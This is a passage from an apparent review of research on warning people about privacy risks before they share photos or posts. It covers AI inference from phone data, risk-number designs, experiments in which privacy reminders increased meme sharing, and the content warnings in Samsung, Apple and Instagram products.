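VeilLens and Imago Obscura both explain a risk and edit the photo, so it is hard to tell whether their users were reacting to the explanation or the edit. Three other studies focused on explaining what a model can infer about someone or how easily a reader could identify them. None used photos alone. One analysed mixed smartphone data, including up to ten photos per person, one asked people about social media videos, and one used written Reddit posts.

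### An app that profiled its users

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built PRIVA-SEE, an app that shows people what an AI model can work out from the data on their phones. They wanted to imitate what an advertising company could do with the permissions that people routinely grant. The 465 participants were US adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They received $15 each and took 33 minutes on average.

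Participants first rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their camera roll, calendar, contacts and location. They then installed PRIVA-SEE and gave it at least partial access to all four. The app favoured screenshots, pictures marked as favourites, folders with names like "private" and photos taken far from home, in order to find revealing photos. It then showed each participant five inferences, one at a time, followed by the model's reasoning for each. Afterwards, participants rated the four permissions again.

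Some of the inferences were very personal. From a screenshot of a betting app, the model inferred that someone had bet on an American football game, and from a photo of an insurance card it extracted the policy number. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. Mistaken inferences were often close to the truth. From pictures of someone next to a horse, the model inferred that the user might own or ride one, but the person in the pictures was the user's daughter.

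Comfort fell for all four permissions. Radway and colleagues report the changes in log-odds, which are hard to interpret, but their statistical model also gives the probability that a typical participant would feel somewhat or very comfortable. For the camera roll, the log-odds of this were 0.061 before the app and 0.061 − 1.132 = −1.071 afterwards:

before: 1 / (1 + e^−0.061) ≈ 52%

after: 1 / (1 + e^1.071) ≈ 26%

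The table gives the same calculation for each permission.

| Permission | Change in log-odds | Comfortable before | Comfortable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera roll | −1.13 | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar | −0.82 | 41% | 24% |
| Location | −0.73 | 40% | 24% |
| Contacts | −0.52 | 19% | 12% |

The fall was smallest for contacts, which few people had been comfortable sharing in the first place.

The camera roll had the largest fall, which is surprising because the model used photos less than any other data. Only 15.1% of its explanations mentioned photos, while 36.3% mentioned location. Each participant saw five inferences, so on average fewer than one drew on a photo, and many participants probably saw none that did. Perhaps seeing an inference from their calendar made people think about what else was on their phone. Or perhaps spending half an hour in a privacy study made them wary of sharing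 photos, whatever the app displayed. A control group that installed the app but saw no inferences could have separated these explanations, but the study didn't have one.

### Accurate inferences and uncomfortable ones

Radway and colleagues conclude that comfort fell most when people found the inferences both accurate and uncomfortable. The evidence is much stronger for discomfort than for accuracy. For the camera roll, their model implies that the odds of a higher comfort rating fell by 83% for participants one standard deviation less comfortable than average with the inferences about them, and by 39% for those one standard deviation more comfortable than average.

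Accuracy made little difference by comparison. Among the less comfortable participants, the fall was 86% for those who rated the inferences about them as more accurate than average and 80% for those who rated them as less accurate. For the camera roll, calendar and location, the data are consistent with accuracy having no effect. The contacts result seems to show a definite effect, but its standard errors are about fifty times smaller than the others, which suggests a problem with the calculation.

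Participants felt comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Many correct inferences concerned things participants didn't mind others knowing, such as the sector they worked in, but a wrong inference could be worrying. The model took one participant for a high earner, and they didn't want the tax authorities or a burglar to make the same mistake. When people disliked an accurate inference, their usual reason (65.3% of cases) was that the information was sensitive or private.

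A photo warning therefore has to matter to the person as well as be correct. The father in the picnic example would have little reason to care if a tool correctly told him that he probably enjoys the outdoors. He has more reason to care if it tells him that strangers can identify the town while his house is empty.

Participants rated a hypothetical request from a social media app, and the study did not record their actual permission settings. Radway and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers. In an optional final question, 52% said they would handle permissions differently. Another 28% said they wouldn't, about a quarter of them because they were already careful, and 13 people said they would be more comfortable sharing data. The researchers observed only one sharing decision, at the start, when every participant gave an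 unfamiliar app access to this data, though after many assurances about security. About half of the eligible people on Prolific declined to take part.

### What video makers said about VLMs

For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, mostly students, for about half an hour each about what VLMs can infer from videos on social media. They gave participants short scenarios and asked them to think about videos they had uploaded, but did not run a model on those videos and show them the results. The interviews are therefore evidence of what participants remembered and believed about VLMs, including from their own use of chatbots.

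Fourteen of the 17 participants said that VLMs could infer locations or activities, and nine described cases in which a model had identified a place directly. One had shared a photo of a pigeon and was "dumbfounded" when the model named the street. Another said a model had been right about the province but wrong about the city. Eight worried that someone could use a VLM to identify them and publish their details, and three participants linked this to their physical safety.

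One participant described it as "terrifying" when a chatbot displayed their name and the place where they had taken a photo, and wondered whether it had read their photo album. They couldn't tell whether the chatbot had used metadata, something visible in the picture or information from elsewhere, so they wouldn't know what to remove next time. Zhang and colleagues recommend that tools highlight the visual evidence for an inference, and one participant asked for a similar tool, one that marks the logos, places and faces that might give information away.

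Participants already had several ways of protecting themselves. Ten of the 17 practised selective disclosure, mostly by not filming or uploading things like their homes, faces or local landmarks. Four limited their audience, for example by sharing only with close friends or choosing obscure tags to attract few viewers. Seven blurred, pixelated or otherwise altered their material. The researchers didn't check these self-reports against what participants had posted. Participants may also have adopted these habits out of concern about human strangers, long before they worried about AI.

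Few participants thought these measures worked completely. One estimated that pixelation was effective about 80% of the time but "merely symbolic" when the landmark was famous. Four doubted that their precautions would do much against a powerful model, and one of them thought only not posting would help. Two others valued the precautions partly for peace of mind. "I don't know if it's reliable, but psychologically it feels effective," one said. Nobody tested the 80% estimate. In Jin and colleagues' location test, blurring the text in street photos barely helped.

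### Finishing a story about a risky post

In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) studied how to tell people the risk that someone will identify them from an anonymous post. They based their warnings on an estimate of how many people fit all the details in the post, a number called *k*. For example, about 170 million women live in the United States, but only about 11 million of them play tennis. Each further detail, such as an age or a town, reduces *k* and so raises the risk.

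The researchers drew comic strips about four Reddit users who needed advice or wanted to discuss something sensitive. In one, Emma wants help with an ex-partner who is harassing her, but she fears that he will recognise her post. She downloads a tool that highlights identifying details and displays a risk estimate. The last panel is empty, and participants wrote what happened next. The 44 participants, all Reddit users in the US, each completed three strips, producing 132 stories. The method let people discuss sensitive situations without revealing anything about themselves.

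The researchers' coding of the stories gives these results:

| What the character did | Stories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the details that the tool had flagged | 80 | 61% |
| Posted without editing | 9 | 7% |
| Did not post | 18 | 14% |
| Unclear | 18 | 14% |

The remaining stories had other endings, such as deleting a post later. Elsewhere in the paper, Krsek and colleagues give slightly different totals of 87 stories about editing and 25 about more drastic self-censorship, including deleting posts and leaving Reddit.

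The 61% figure comes from made-up stories about characters such as Emma, so it is weaker evidence than the same result from a real warning, which would be impressive. Participants didn't say what they would do themselves, and a story in which the character ignores the tool is dull. Every character was also worried about being identified before the tool appeared, whereas a photo warning would have to create that worry in someone like the father in the picnic example. Participants made up the endings in which characters stay anonymous, so those endings are no evidence that the edits would work.

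The stories are more useful for testing whether people understood the estimates. One design showed *k* as a plain number, another placed it on a meter, and a third used the labels low, moderate and high. The fourth showed who might identify the writer, such as "people you know", and the fifth showed how much each detail added to the risk. The table counts the responses in which a participant or character had each problem.

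| Design | Misread the result | Found its meaning unclear | Found it too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matching people, plain or on a meter | 11 | 22 | 9 |
| Added risk from each detail | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Low, moderate or high risk | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Who might identify the writer | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The top row combines two designs, so it covers about twice as many stories as each of the others. Even so, people misread only the designs with numbers. They complained more often that the designs without numbers were vague. Nobody misread "moderate", but this may be weak evidence in its favour, because a word without an exact meaning is hard to misread.

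### How the same number can reassure or alarm

Participants interpreted the number 20 differently. One correctly understood that only 20 people in the world matched the character's description, and wrote that she deleted the post. Another thought that about 20% of the population matched, and wrote that the character felt more at ease and left his post unchanged.

A third participant imagined that Mel, who wants to report misconduct at work, would feel relieved by a "1 in every 20" result. Krsek and colleagues interpret this to mean the participant believed Mel had a 1 in 20 chance of being identified. That would be the chance if a stranger picked one of the 20 matching people at random. But Mel's employer could narrow the 20 down to people who work there, and Mel is probably the only one.

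Numbers could also cause too much alarm. When *k* was 100, one participant took it as a 100% chance of identification and another as the highest possible risk score. *k* goes down as the risk goes up, unlike most scores that people know from other software.

Alarm was much more common than relief. Participants described negative feelings after seeing the tool's output in 63 responses and positive feelings in six. At least two of those six seem to have come from a misunderstanding. But relief can do more damage, because someone who wrongly feels safe has no reason to look at the post again.

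### An inference, a label or a probability

A tool could warn the father with a concrete inference (the gate looks like the Sterntor in Bonn), a severity label (his photo has a high location risk) or a probability (a stranger has a 40% chance of finding the place). None of the three studies compared all three types of warning on the same material, so the evidence for choosing between them is indirect.

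Probability is likely the weakest choice for a photo. Krsek and colleagues showed how easily people misread a risk number, and with a photo it is also unclear which number to give, because some models locate pictures far better than others. A model's average test score also isn't the probability that it will locate the father's picture, since the gate may be much easier to recognise than an average street.

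Labels are short, and they do affect people. *Bolder is Better* (2021) describes a 2007 experiment with 220 students, in which warning labels on a website made them perceive more risk. But that only helps if people had been underestimating the risk. The review *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people overestimated the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines when they read official terms such as "common" or "very rare" without numbers. The father also couldn't tell from "High location risk" what the risk is or what to change. Labels may be more useful for showing someone with 30 holiday photos which warnings to read first.

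A concrete inference is useful because the father can check it immediately. A correct one also shows him what a stranger's model could do, but a wrong one may lead him to conclude that the photo is safe, even though another model might get it right. The PRIVA-SEE results suggest that he also needs a reason to find the inference sensitive, so the warning should mention the consequence, for example that people who know where he lives could tell that he is away.

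Telling people what a model can infer may not be enough to help them prevent it. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, gave 240 US adults short synthetic texts, told them which personal attribute a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. In one case, a participant deleted "career-wise" but left "MBA", which revealed the writer's education.

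Most rewrites involved paraphrasing, which often changed the wording but kept the clue. In a sample that Wang and colleagues examined, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time and replacing a specific detail with a more general one worked 67% of the time. They deliberately included many successful rewrites, so these figures are useful for comparing the methods but overstate how often they succeed. A more general description can still be too specific. One text was about a ghost in the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT changed the palace's name to "a famous palace" but kept the mentions of an executed monarch and ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant succeeded by also removing the monarch and the halls.

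If a warning said only that his photo reveals the location as Bonn, the father could make the same mistake, covering a street sign but leaving the gate visible. The evidence therefore favours a warning that names the place, points out all the clues the model can find and says who could use the information.

### From posts and phone data to photos

People would probably misread risk numbers for photos in the same ways, because the mistakes come from how people understand numbers rather than from the posts. But *k* is less useful for a photo, because if the girl's face is clearly visible, the number of matching people is already close to one, whatever else the picture contains.

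The editing rates are much less likely to carry over to photos. A Reddit user can change "my MBA" to "my degree" in seconds and lose little, but removing a gate from a family photo takes more work and changes what the picture shows. People may also find it harder to judge beforehand what AI can infer from a photo. In the text study by Wang and colleagues, people recognised location as inferable more often than any other attribute, in 67% of cases, while most users of the photo app were surprised by what it could locate. However, the two studies measured different things, and people who saw the VeilLens examples were only mildly surprised.

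PRIVA-SEE did use photos, but many of its published examples were screenshots and cards full of readable text, and few relied on subtle cues like the style of a gate. It also dealt with giving a company access to a whole camera roll. That is easy to refuse, because the person gets little in return for any single picture. The father has a specific reason to post one photo for his relatives, and he may do so even if he would never let an app search the rest of his album.

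## Experiments in which privacy reminders raised willingness to share

Most of the studies so far had no control group, so they could have missed a warning that made people more willing to share. In *Influencing Photo Sharing Decisions on Social Media*, Amon, Hasan and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to see a privacy reminder or a plain question, and found that the reminder made people more willing to share.

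### One reminder and 98 photos of strangers

Amon and colleagues wanted to protect people whose pictures become memes, captioned images shared online. The person in a meme often doesn't know the people sharing it and has no way to stop them. The researchers collected 98 captioned photos from sites such as Reddit and Pinterest, leaving out any that seemed to include children. One showed a couple among thousands of flowers that the husband had planted for his blind wife, and another mocked a smiling person's bad teeth.

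First, 400 people rated how positively or negatively each photo portrayed the person in it. The researchers used these ratings to sort the photos into four groups, from very negative to very positive.

In the main experiment, 379 people recruited through Mechanical Turk rated how likely they were to share each photo, from −3 (extremely unlikely) to 3 (extremely likely). The baseline group answered "How likely are you to share this photo on social media?" The privacy group's question began with "Taking into account the privacy of the person in the photo", and a third group's began with "If this was a photo of you". The wording stayed the same for every photo, so each person in the privacy group read the reminder 98 times.

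The average rating was −0.88 in the baseline group and −0.42 in the privacy group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The third group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Dividing the difference by the typical spread of people's averages gives a standardised effect:

pooled standard deviation = √((1.49² + 1.32²) / 2) ≈ 1.41

effect = (−0.42 − (−0.88)) / 1.41 ≈ 0.33

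Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the averages follow a bell curve, a random person from the privacy group would be more willing to share than a random person from the baseline group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the reminder did nothing. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 points.

Both averages are below zero, so people leaned against sharing with or without the reminder. But the reminder made them less reluctant, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

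### Unflattering photos and frequent sharers

The table shows the average ratings for each group of photos.

| Question | Very negative | Negative | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | −1.09 | −0.98 | −0.81 | −0.62 |
| "If this was a photo of you" | −1.11 | −0.80 | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Privacy reminder | −0.73 | −0.53 | −0.30 | −0.08 |

Ratings were higher with the privacy reminder in every column, and the difference was significant for all but the very negative photos. The increase may be harmless for flattering photos, because someone who thinks about the husband with the flowers may decide that he would be glad for others to see what he did. People are much less likely to reach that conclusion about the negative photos, but the average rating for those still rose by 0.45 points.

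Asking people to imagine themselves in the photo significantly raised their stated willingness to share it only when the photo was very positive. This is less surprising, because many people like sharing flattering pictures of themselves. The question also put the participant's own privacy at stake instead of a stranger's, so it is a poor test of whether people care about strangers.

People who often posted photos in everyday life were more willing to share every kind of photo in the experiment. Their average rating was close to zero, compared with about −1.3 for infrequent sharers, a gap more than twice as large as the effect of the reminder. However, the reminder's effect did not differ significantly between frequent sharers and other people, so the study gives no reason to think that posting habits predict who will react badly to a reminder.

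### What people wrote about their reasons

To find out why the reminder had backfired, Amon and colleagues asked another 100 people to explain their decisions. Half answered the plain question, and half answered the one with the privacy reminder. Each person saw six photos, chosen because they had shown the largest differences in the main experiment. Coders who did not know which question a participant had seen then sorted the answers by theme.

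| Theme in the answer | Plain question | Privacy reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Not concerned about the person's privacy | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| Concerned about the person's privacy | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Relates to the photo personally | 17.6% | 8.0% |
| Does not relate to it personally | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| Finds the photo funny | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Does not find it funny | 33.0% | 29.7% |

Only the first and third rows show significant differences. One participant reasoned that a grandmother willing to wear a certain shirt in public probably wanted people to photograph her, so her privacy was not a concern.

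According to the researchers' model, the reminder made the odds of dismissing privacy nearly 16 times higher. That estimate is very uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from about 2 to 130 times. Participants also tended to give similar reasons for all six photos, so a few people may have supplied most of the dismissive answers.

Amon and colleagues conclude that the reminder made people less concerned about others' privacy. But people who answered the plain question may have been just as unconcerned and had no reason to mention it. Comments expressing concern also became more common with the reminder, although that increase could be due to chance. Still, when the reminder led people to write about privacy, they dismissed it more often than they worried about it.

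### The same reminder with an eight-second delay

Because people may make worse decisions when they answer quickly, Hasan, Bertenthal and colleagues (2021), in *Your Photo is so Funny that I don’t Mind Violating Your Privacy*, repeated the experiment with 437 new participants and made them wait eight seconds before answering. They used the same photos and the same three questions. They call the privacy question an explicit warning, but its wording was no stronger than in 2020.

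The privacy reminder again made people more willing to share. Average willingness was −1.10 with the plain question, −0.80 with the privacy reminder and −0.76 when people imagined themselves in the photo. This time, both increases over the plain question were significant.

The privacy reminder raised willingness to share by 0.30 points in Hasan and colleagues' experiment, compared with 0.46 in the first experiment in 2020. The standardised effects, 0.13 and 0.33, don't seem to be comparable, because an effect of 0.13 implies a spread of about 2.3 points, which fits individual ratings better than people's averages.

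Everyone had to wait, including the baseline group, so the experiment can't show whether the delay changed how much people wanted to share. It does suggest that hasty clicking alone didn't cause the backfire. Both experiments came from largely the same researchers and used the same 98 memes, so a repeat by another team with different photos would be stronger evidence.

Hasan and colleagues also used a questionnaire about sense of humour to sort participants into three groups. The 176 "humour endorsers" joked a lot, including at their own and other people's expense. The 148 "self-enhancers" favoured friendly humour and avoided mockery, and the 113 "humour deniers" used less humour of every kind. When asked the plain question, endorsers were the most willing to share very negative photos, averaging −0.85 compared with −1.45 for deniers and −1.66 for self-enhancers.

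The privacy reminder significantly raised willingness to share only among the deniers, but it did so for every kind of photo. For very negative photos, their average willingness rose from −1.45 to −0.89. Imagining themselves in the photo had no such effect on deniers. It made the other two groups more willing to share, but only when the photo was flattering.

These group results are less certain than the overall one. The 113 deniers were divided among three questions, leaving about 38 people for each, and the lack of a significant effect in the other groups doesn't prove there was none. Across all the photos, the three groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to the questions, so it would be premature to design different warnings for people with different senses of humour.

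### Educational videos and a story that backfired

In *Bottom-up psychosocial interventions for interdependent privacy*, Washburn, Tanni and colleagues (2023) tried explaining the problem before people saw any photos. They randomly assigned 395 people to watch one of three short animated videos or none. The concept video introduced "privacy pirating", their name for sharing other people's information without permission, and described its effects. The facts video added statistics, and the story video added two accounts of people who had been harmed. The researchers invented the statistics because they had found too few real ones, and told participants so afterwards.

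Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to share each of 68 memes. None of the videos made a significant difference to the average rating across all the memes.

Washburn and colleagues report that the concept and facts videos did reduce sharing of unflattering memes. However, their own model implies that the reductions were small. Other people had rated how positively each meme portrayed its subject, also from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.06. For a clearly unflattering meme, rated 2.3, the model gives these changes in willingness to share:

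concept video: −0.25 + (0.02 × 2.3) ≈ −0.20 points

facts video: −0.30 + (0.06 × 2.3) ≈ −0.16 points

The standard errors are roughly 0.14 points, so either reduction could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the facts video made people distinguish more sharply between flattering and unflattering memes.

The effect of the story video depended on how serious people considered such privacy violations, again on a scale from 1 to 5:

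change in willingness to share = 1.72 − (0.44 × seriousness rating)

Someone who rated the problem 2 would be 0.84 points more willing to share after the stories, while someone who rated it 5 would be 0.48 points less willing. The average rating was 3.83, close to the point where the two effects cancel out, which is why the video seemed to have no effect overall.

The researchers kept the stories ordinary so that viewers would feel it could happen to anyone. In one, a stranger photographed a cashier at work and the picture went viral. The researchers suspect that such mild examples confirmed some viewers' belief that the problem was minor. But participants rated the problem's seriousness after the video, and some had already rated the memes by then. Those who had just agreed to share many memes may have been reluctant to call the practice serious.

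Viewers rated the videos' effectiveness at 4.14 out of 5 on average, much higher than the results justified. Many asked for more real-life examples, although the story video was the one that had backfired. This is a reason to be careful with the high ratings people gave Imago Obscura and VeilLens, since users can find a warning convincing and still be just as willing to share.

### Why a reminder might backfire

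The wording of the privacy question may partly explain why the reminders raised willingness to share. "Taking into account the privacy of the person in the photo" is meant as an instruction, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that someone has already dealt with privacy. None of the experiments tested this. A simple test would compare the original question with a separate sentence, such as "This person may not have agreed to appear here."

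Hasan and colleagues suggest instead that the reminder narrowed people's attention. People might normally decide not to share a meme for many reasons, such as that it is unfunny, would mean nothing to their friends or would make them look bad. Someone who has just read about privacy may consider only whether sharing would violate it, and may decide that it wouldn't if the picture is already all over the internet. Research Outreach's *How can we understand photo-sharing decisions on social media* (2022), an article produced with the research team, also favours this explanation. Narrowed attention would also explain the result for humour deniers, who normally have little reason to share memes.

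The written answers only partly support this explanation. People who saw the reminder mentioned a personal connection to the photo less often, which fits. But they were almost as likely as people who didn't see it to say that a photo wasn't funny, and equally likely to say that it had nothing to do with them. If the reminder had pushed such objections aside, both answers should have become rarer.

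Reactance, the urge to do the opposite of what one is told, could also explain the result. Participants read the same reminder 98 times, which could have annoyed them. If annoyance were the cause, the gap between the groups should have grown during the experiment. Amon and colleagues found no significant change in ratings from the earlier photos to the later ones, but they analysed all three groups together, so they could have missed a growing gap. They could check this with the data they already have. The themes that coders found in the written answers also include no complaints about the reminder.

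Hasan and colleagues argue that reactance can't be the explanation because only humour deniers responded to the reminder. That argument isn't very strong, since some people resent instructions more than others. The story video's effect on people who thought the problem was minor also fits reactance, though they may have just disagreed with the message.

Amon and colleagues also wonder whether the reminder made people feel more in control of the stranger's privacy and therefore less worried about it. Control had a similar effect in the experiments by Brandimarte and colleagues. However, the reminder gave participants no new control, and Amon and colleagues did not measure whether it made them feel more in control.

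A related idea is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave less well afterwards. Thinking about a stranger's privacy might feel like a good deed. The experiments did not test this directly, because the researchers never asked participants how they felt about themselves after reading the reminder.

It is also possible that people concentrated on the joke and forgot about the person. *Socio Technical Strategies for Enhancing Privacy in Photo Sharing* describes a related eye-tracking study by the research team, with 59 participants and 40 memes, which tested whether people who pay more attention to the caption are less concerned about privacy. Focusing on the joke might explain why people share cruel memes in general, but it does not explain the effect of the reminder well. In the written answers, people who saw the reminder called the photos funny slightly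 less often and mentioned the person in them slightly more often (25% compared with 19.3%). Neither difference was significant, but both are the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

Narrowed attention fits the results best of these explanations, but there is still little evidence for it. Researchers can be fairly confident that this particular reminder backfired with these memes, even though they don't know why.

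### The argument about Apple's child-safety warnings

In August 2021 Apple announced that its Messages app would warn children about sexually explicit pictures and, if a child was 12 or under, tell the parents when the child viewed or shared one. In The Conversation's *Could Apple's child safety feature backfire*, members of the research team argued that such warnings could increase risky sharing. They cited their own experiments, as well as teenagers' curiosity and desire to challenge their parents, and suggested that a warning from Apple might become a badge of honour. They urged the company to work with researchers to learn how children would respond.

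It was sensible to ask for the feature to be tested, but the experiments are weak evidence that it would backfire. The participants were adults rating memes, and their "warning" was half a sentence at the start of a question. Apple's warning also blurred the picture, offered help and told children that they didn't have to look. The article overstates the resemblance when it describes the team's reminders as similar to Apple's warnings. Research Outreach's later account is more cautious, saying that the warnings may not work for all children at all times and could be counterproductive.

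Apple does not appear to have replied to this argument directly. KERO's *iPhone tool for parents makes teens consider consequences of sexting* reports that the company left out the messages to parents when it released the feature in iOS 15.2. Homayoun, an expert interviewed by the television station, welcomed the change. She said no company could ensure that the resulting conversation with a parent would be safe, for example if a child's family didn't know that the child was gay. She objected to alerting parents, so her comments don't settle whether warning the child would lead to more sharing.

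### From strangers' memes to a family photo

A warning is less likely to backfire with the father's picnic photo than with the memes. Participants could tell themselves that a meme was already public, but nobody outside the family has seen his photo yet. They were also judging strangers, while he is deciding about his own daughter. Finally, they started out reluctant to share, whereas he already wants to post the photo, so a warning has less room to make him more willing.

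The reminder in the experiments contained no information about what a photo revealed, so people had to judge the risk themselves. A VLM warning can name a specific risk, such as a recognisable gate.

Specific warnings have reduced sharing in some experiments. Franz and Benlian (2022), in *Exploring interdependent privacy*, showed 330 Instagram users in the EU a screenshot in which the app asked for access to their address book. Half saw the normal request. The others saw a warning that the app would receive their contacts' phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and had to tick a box confirming that their contacts had agreed. The share who chose to give access fell from 18.7% to 7.9%, a 58% reduction. The paper reports a 62% reduction in likelihood, but that figure refers to the odds.

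The warning may not explain the whole effect, because few people have asked everyone in their address book for permission, so most would have had to lie when ticking the box to grant access. The experiment also involved contact details rather than photos, and participants only said what they would do. Still, the result agrees with Li and Caine's study of photo-sharing interfaces, in which flagging sensitive content made people less willing to share. No experiment described here compared a general reminder with a specific warning about the same photos, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the wording.

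Some VLM warnings could resemble the reminder that backfired. A tool that detected the parked car might only remind the father to consider its owner's privacy. He could reply, like the participant who wrote about the grandmother, that the car was in a public place anyway. The warning would probably be more useful if it explained that someone who knows the owner could tell from the number plate where the car was that day.

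A vague reminder about his daughter might not do much either. Research Outreach describes a survey of 493 American parents of young children. Most of those active on social media posted pictures of their children and felt comfortable doing so without the child's permission. Such parents could easily read a message about a child's privacy, see no problem and post the photo.

If reminders backfire because they narrow people's attention, even an accurate warning about the gate might lead the father to replace the gate, consider the matter settled and never ask whether his daughter wants her face online.

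## Warnings in phones and social networks

Phone makers and social networks already warn people about some of the pictures they are about to share, but these warnings cover far less than the research tools do. Samsung looks for personal information such as ID cards, while Apple and Instagram look mainly for nudity. None of the three companies describes checking for contextual cues, so the father could probably share his picnic photo from any of their products without being warned that the stone gate reveals the town.

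| Feature | What triggers it | Default | What it takes to continue | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's Private Share alert | Sharing an image or file with personal information | Users turn on private sharing themselves | Not stated | Not stated |
| Samsung's Privacy Protection | The user selects it in the share menu | Runs only on request | Nothing, since users can share without it | Probably on the phone, but unconfirmed |
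| Apple's Communication Safety | A child receives or is about to send a picture with apparent nudity, gore or violence | On for under-18s | Confirming the choice after further warnings, plus a parent's passcode for under-13s who want to view a picture | On the device |
| Instagram's nudity protection | Someone sends, forwards or receives an apparent nude in a private message | On for under-18s, while adults get a prompt to turn it on | Getting past a message, or tapping to see a blurred picture | On the device |

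### Samsung's ID card alert and blurring tool

Samsung's *Private Share* lets owners of Galaxy phones send a file to up to five people, stop them from forwarding it, set an expiry date and withdraw access later. It also alerts users who are about to share personal information, such as an ID card in Samsung's example. The alert is part of a tool that restricts access, so users who take it seriously already have a safer way to send the file. However, recipients also need Private Share, which doesn't work on iPhones, so the father couldn't use it to reach all his relatives.

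Samsung's guide doesn't give the wording of the alert or explain how the phone recognises an ID card. It also leaves unclear whether people see the alert before they turn on private sharing. If they don't, the alert reaches only people who have already chosen a more careful way to send the file.

Privacy Protection is a separate Samsung feature that finds sensitive details in a picture and blurs them. *One UI 8.5 can protect sensitive info in images you share* (Shaik, 2025) described it shortly before Samsung released that version of its phone software. Users select the feature under "More" in the share menu. They can choose what to hide and compare the edited picture with the original before sending it. *One UI 8.5 may save you from accidentally sharing private info* (Android Authority, 2025) gives the example of a picture containing a driving licence.

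According to BGR's *Samsung May Bring One Of China's Best Android Privacy Features*, the feature doesn't run automatically. In Fogg's terms, it is a facilitator without a signal. People may look for it after photographing a passport, but they have no reason to if they haven't noticed a letter on the table with their address on it.

Samsung had previously offered Privacy Protection only in China, and Shaik reported that the company planned to bring it to phones worldwide. All three reports are based on a leak from before the release, so they don't confirm which countries received the feature. Shaik and Android Authority both guess that it runs on Gemini Nano, Google's small AI model for phones.

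### Apple's warnings for children

Apple designed Communication Safety for children's devices. It originally checked only photos, and only for nudity, but Apple later extended it to videos, and iOS 27 added gore and violence. When a child is about to send such a picture, the device blurs it and displays a warning, along with ways to get help, such as messaging a trusted adult, and reassurance that it's fine not to send anything. An early test version described sensitive pictures as showing "body parts that are usually covered", according to MacRumors' *Apple's Messages Communication Safety Explained*.

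A child who still wants to send the picture must confirm the choice, and the software suggests letting a parent look at it first. But if the parents have set a passcode, a child under 13 can't view a flagged picture until one of them enters the code.

The feature is on by default for everyone under 18, but it works only if the child has a child account in a family group. It covers Apple's own messaging and file sharing, as well as pictures that a child chooses to share in some other apps. Outside developers can also build Apple's nudity check into their own software. A similar feature for adults, called Sensitive Content Warning, is off by default, and Apple presents it mainly as protection from pictures that other people send.

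Apple's descriptions include no figures on how often children stop after a warning, so they can't settle the argument that such warnings might backfire.

### Instagram's messages before sending and forwarding

Meta's *New Tools to Help Protect Against Sextortion and Intimate Image Abuse* (2024) describes nudity protection, a feature for private messages on Instagram. Sextortion is blackmail with intimate pictures, and scammers often obtain the pictures by sending someone else's nudes first and asking for some in return. The feature therefore blurs nude images that arrive and also shows a message to people who send one of their own or try to forward one they have received.

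The message to senders is fairly specific about what could go wrong and what they can do about it. 404 Media's *Instagram will automatically blur nudes in direct messages* quotes it as warning that "Others can screenshot or forward your photos without you knowing." The message adds that people can unsend a photo, though others may already have seen it. But the option to unsend might make people feel more in control than they are, and the students in Brandimarte and colleagues' experiments disclosed more when they felt in control.

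Meta announced the first tests of the blurring in April 2024. According to Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026), it reached teenagers that September, about six years after Meta executives emailed each other about explicit messages to minors. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that the company had introduced other protections in the meantime, such as limits on which adults could message teenagers.

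### Narrow detectors and VLMs

Apple and Meta describe their detectors only as machine learning that runs on the device. Malwarebytes calls Instagram's detector a classifier, and Apple's does a similar job, so both are probably narrow detectors trained to recognise a few kinds of content. They don't need to explain a picture in words, as a VLM can, because the warning can be the same for every nude image. Because the check runs on the device, it can work in encrypted chats, where Meta can't see the images unless someone reports them.

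It isn't clear whether any of the four features uses a VLM. Privacy Protection is the most likely to, if the guess about Gemini Nano is right, but software can also find an ID card with text recognition and a small classifier. These warnings are therefore better evidence of how people respond to being interrupted than of how they respond to an inference about their own photo.

### How hard it should be to continue

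Companies can make a warning easy to dismiss or hard to get past. Research on computer security warnings suggests that both choices have drawbacks. *Conducting Usable Security Studies* (Cranor, 2015) describes a lab study in which 100 people saw browser warnings while visiting a library catalogue and a bank. Most people using Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2 ignored the warnings. Most people using Firefox 3 obeyed them because they couldn't work out the four steps needed to continue. They obeyed even at the library, where they had little to lose.

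A high rate of obedience can mean that people found a warning confusing rather than convincing. A warning that is easy to bypass can also reassure people. In a related study of fake shopping emails, one participant reasoned that a website couldn't be that bad if the browser still let them proceed.

Making people put in extra effort to dismiss a warning seems to reduce habituation. Cranor describes an experiment in which 872 people dismissed as many pop-up windows as they could before time ran out. Partway through, the text changed to offer them a chance to finish early. Only 14% of those with an ordinary window noticed immediately, compared with 73% of those who had to type something before they could continue.

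Few people would put up with typing something before sharing every holiday photo. They might accept it for nudes or photos of a passport, which most people share rarely. A VLM tool that found a privacy risk in about half of all pictures, as Ma and colleagues' phone app did, would have to take much less effort to use or warn much less often.

### Meta's figures for its warnings

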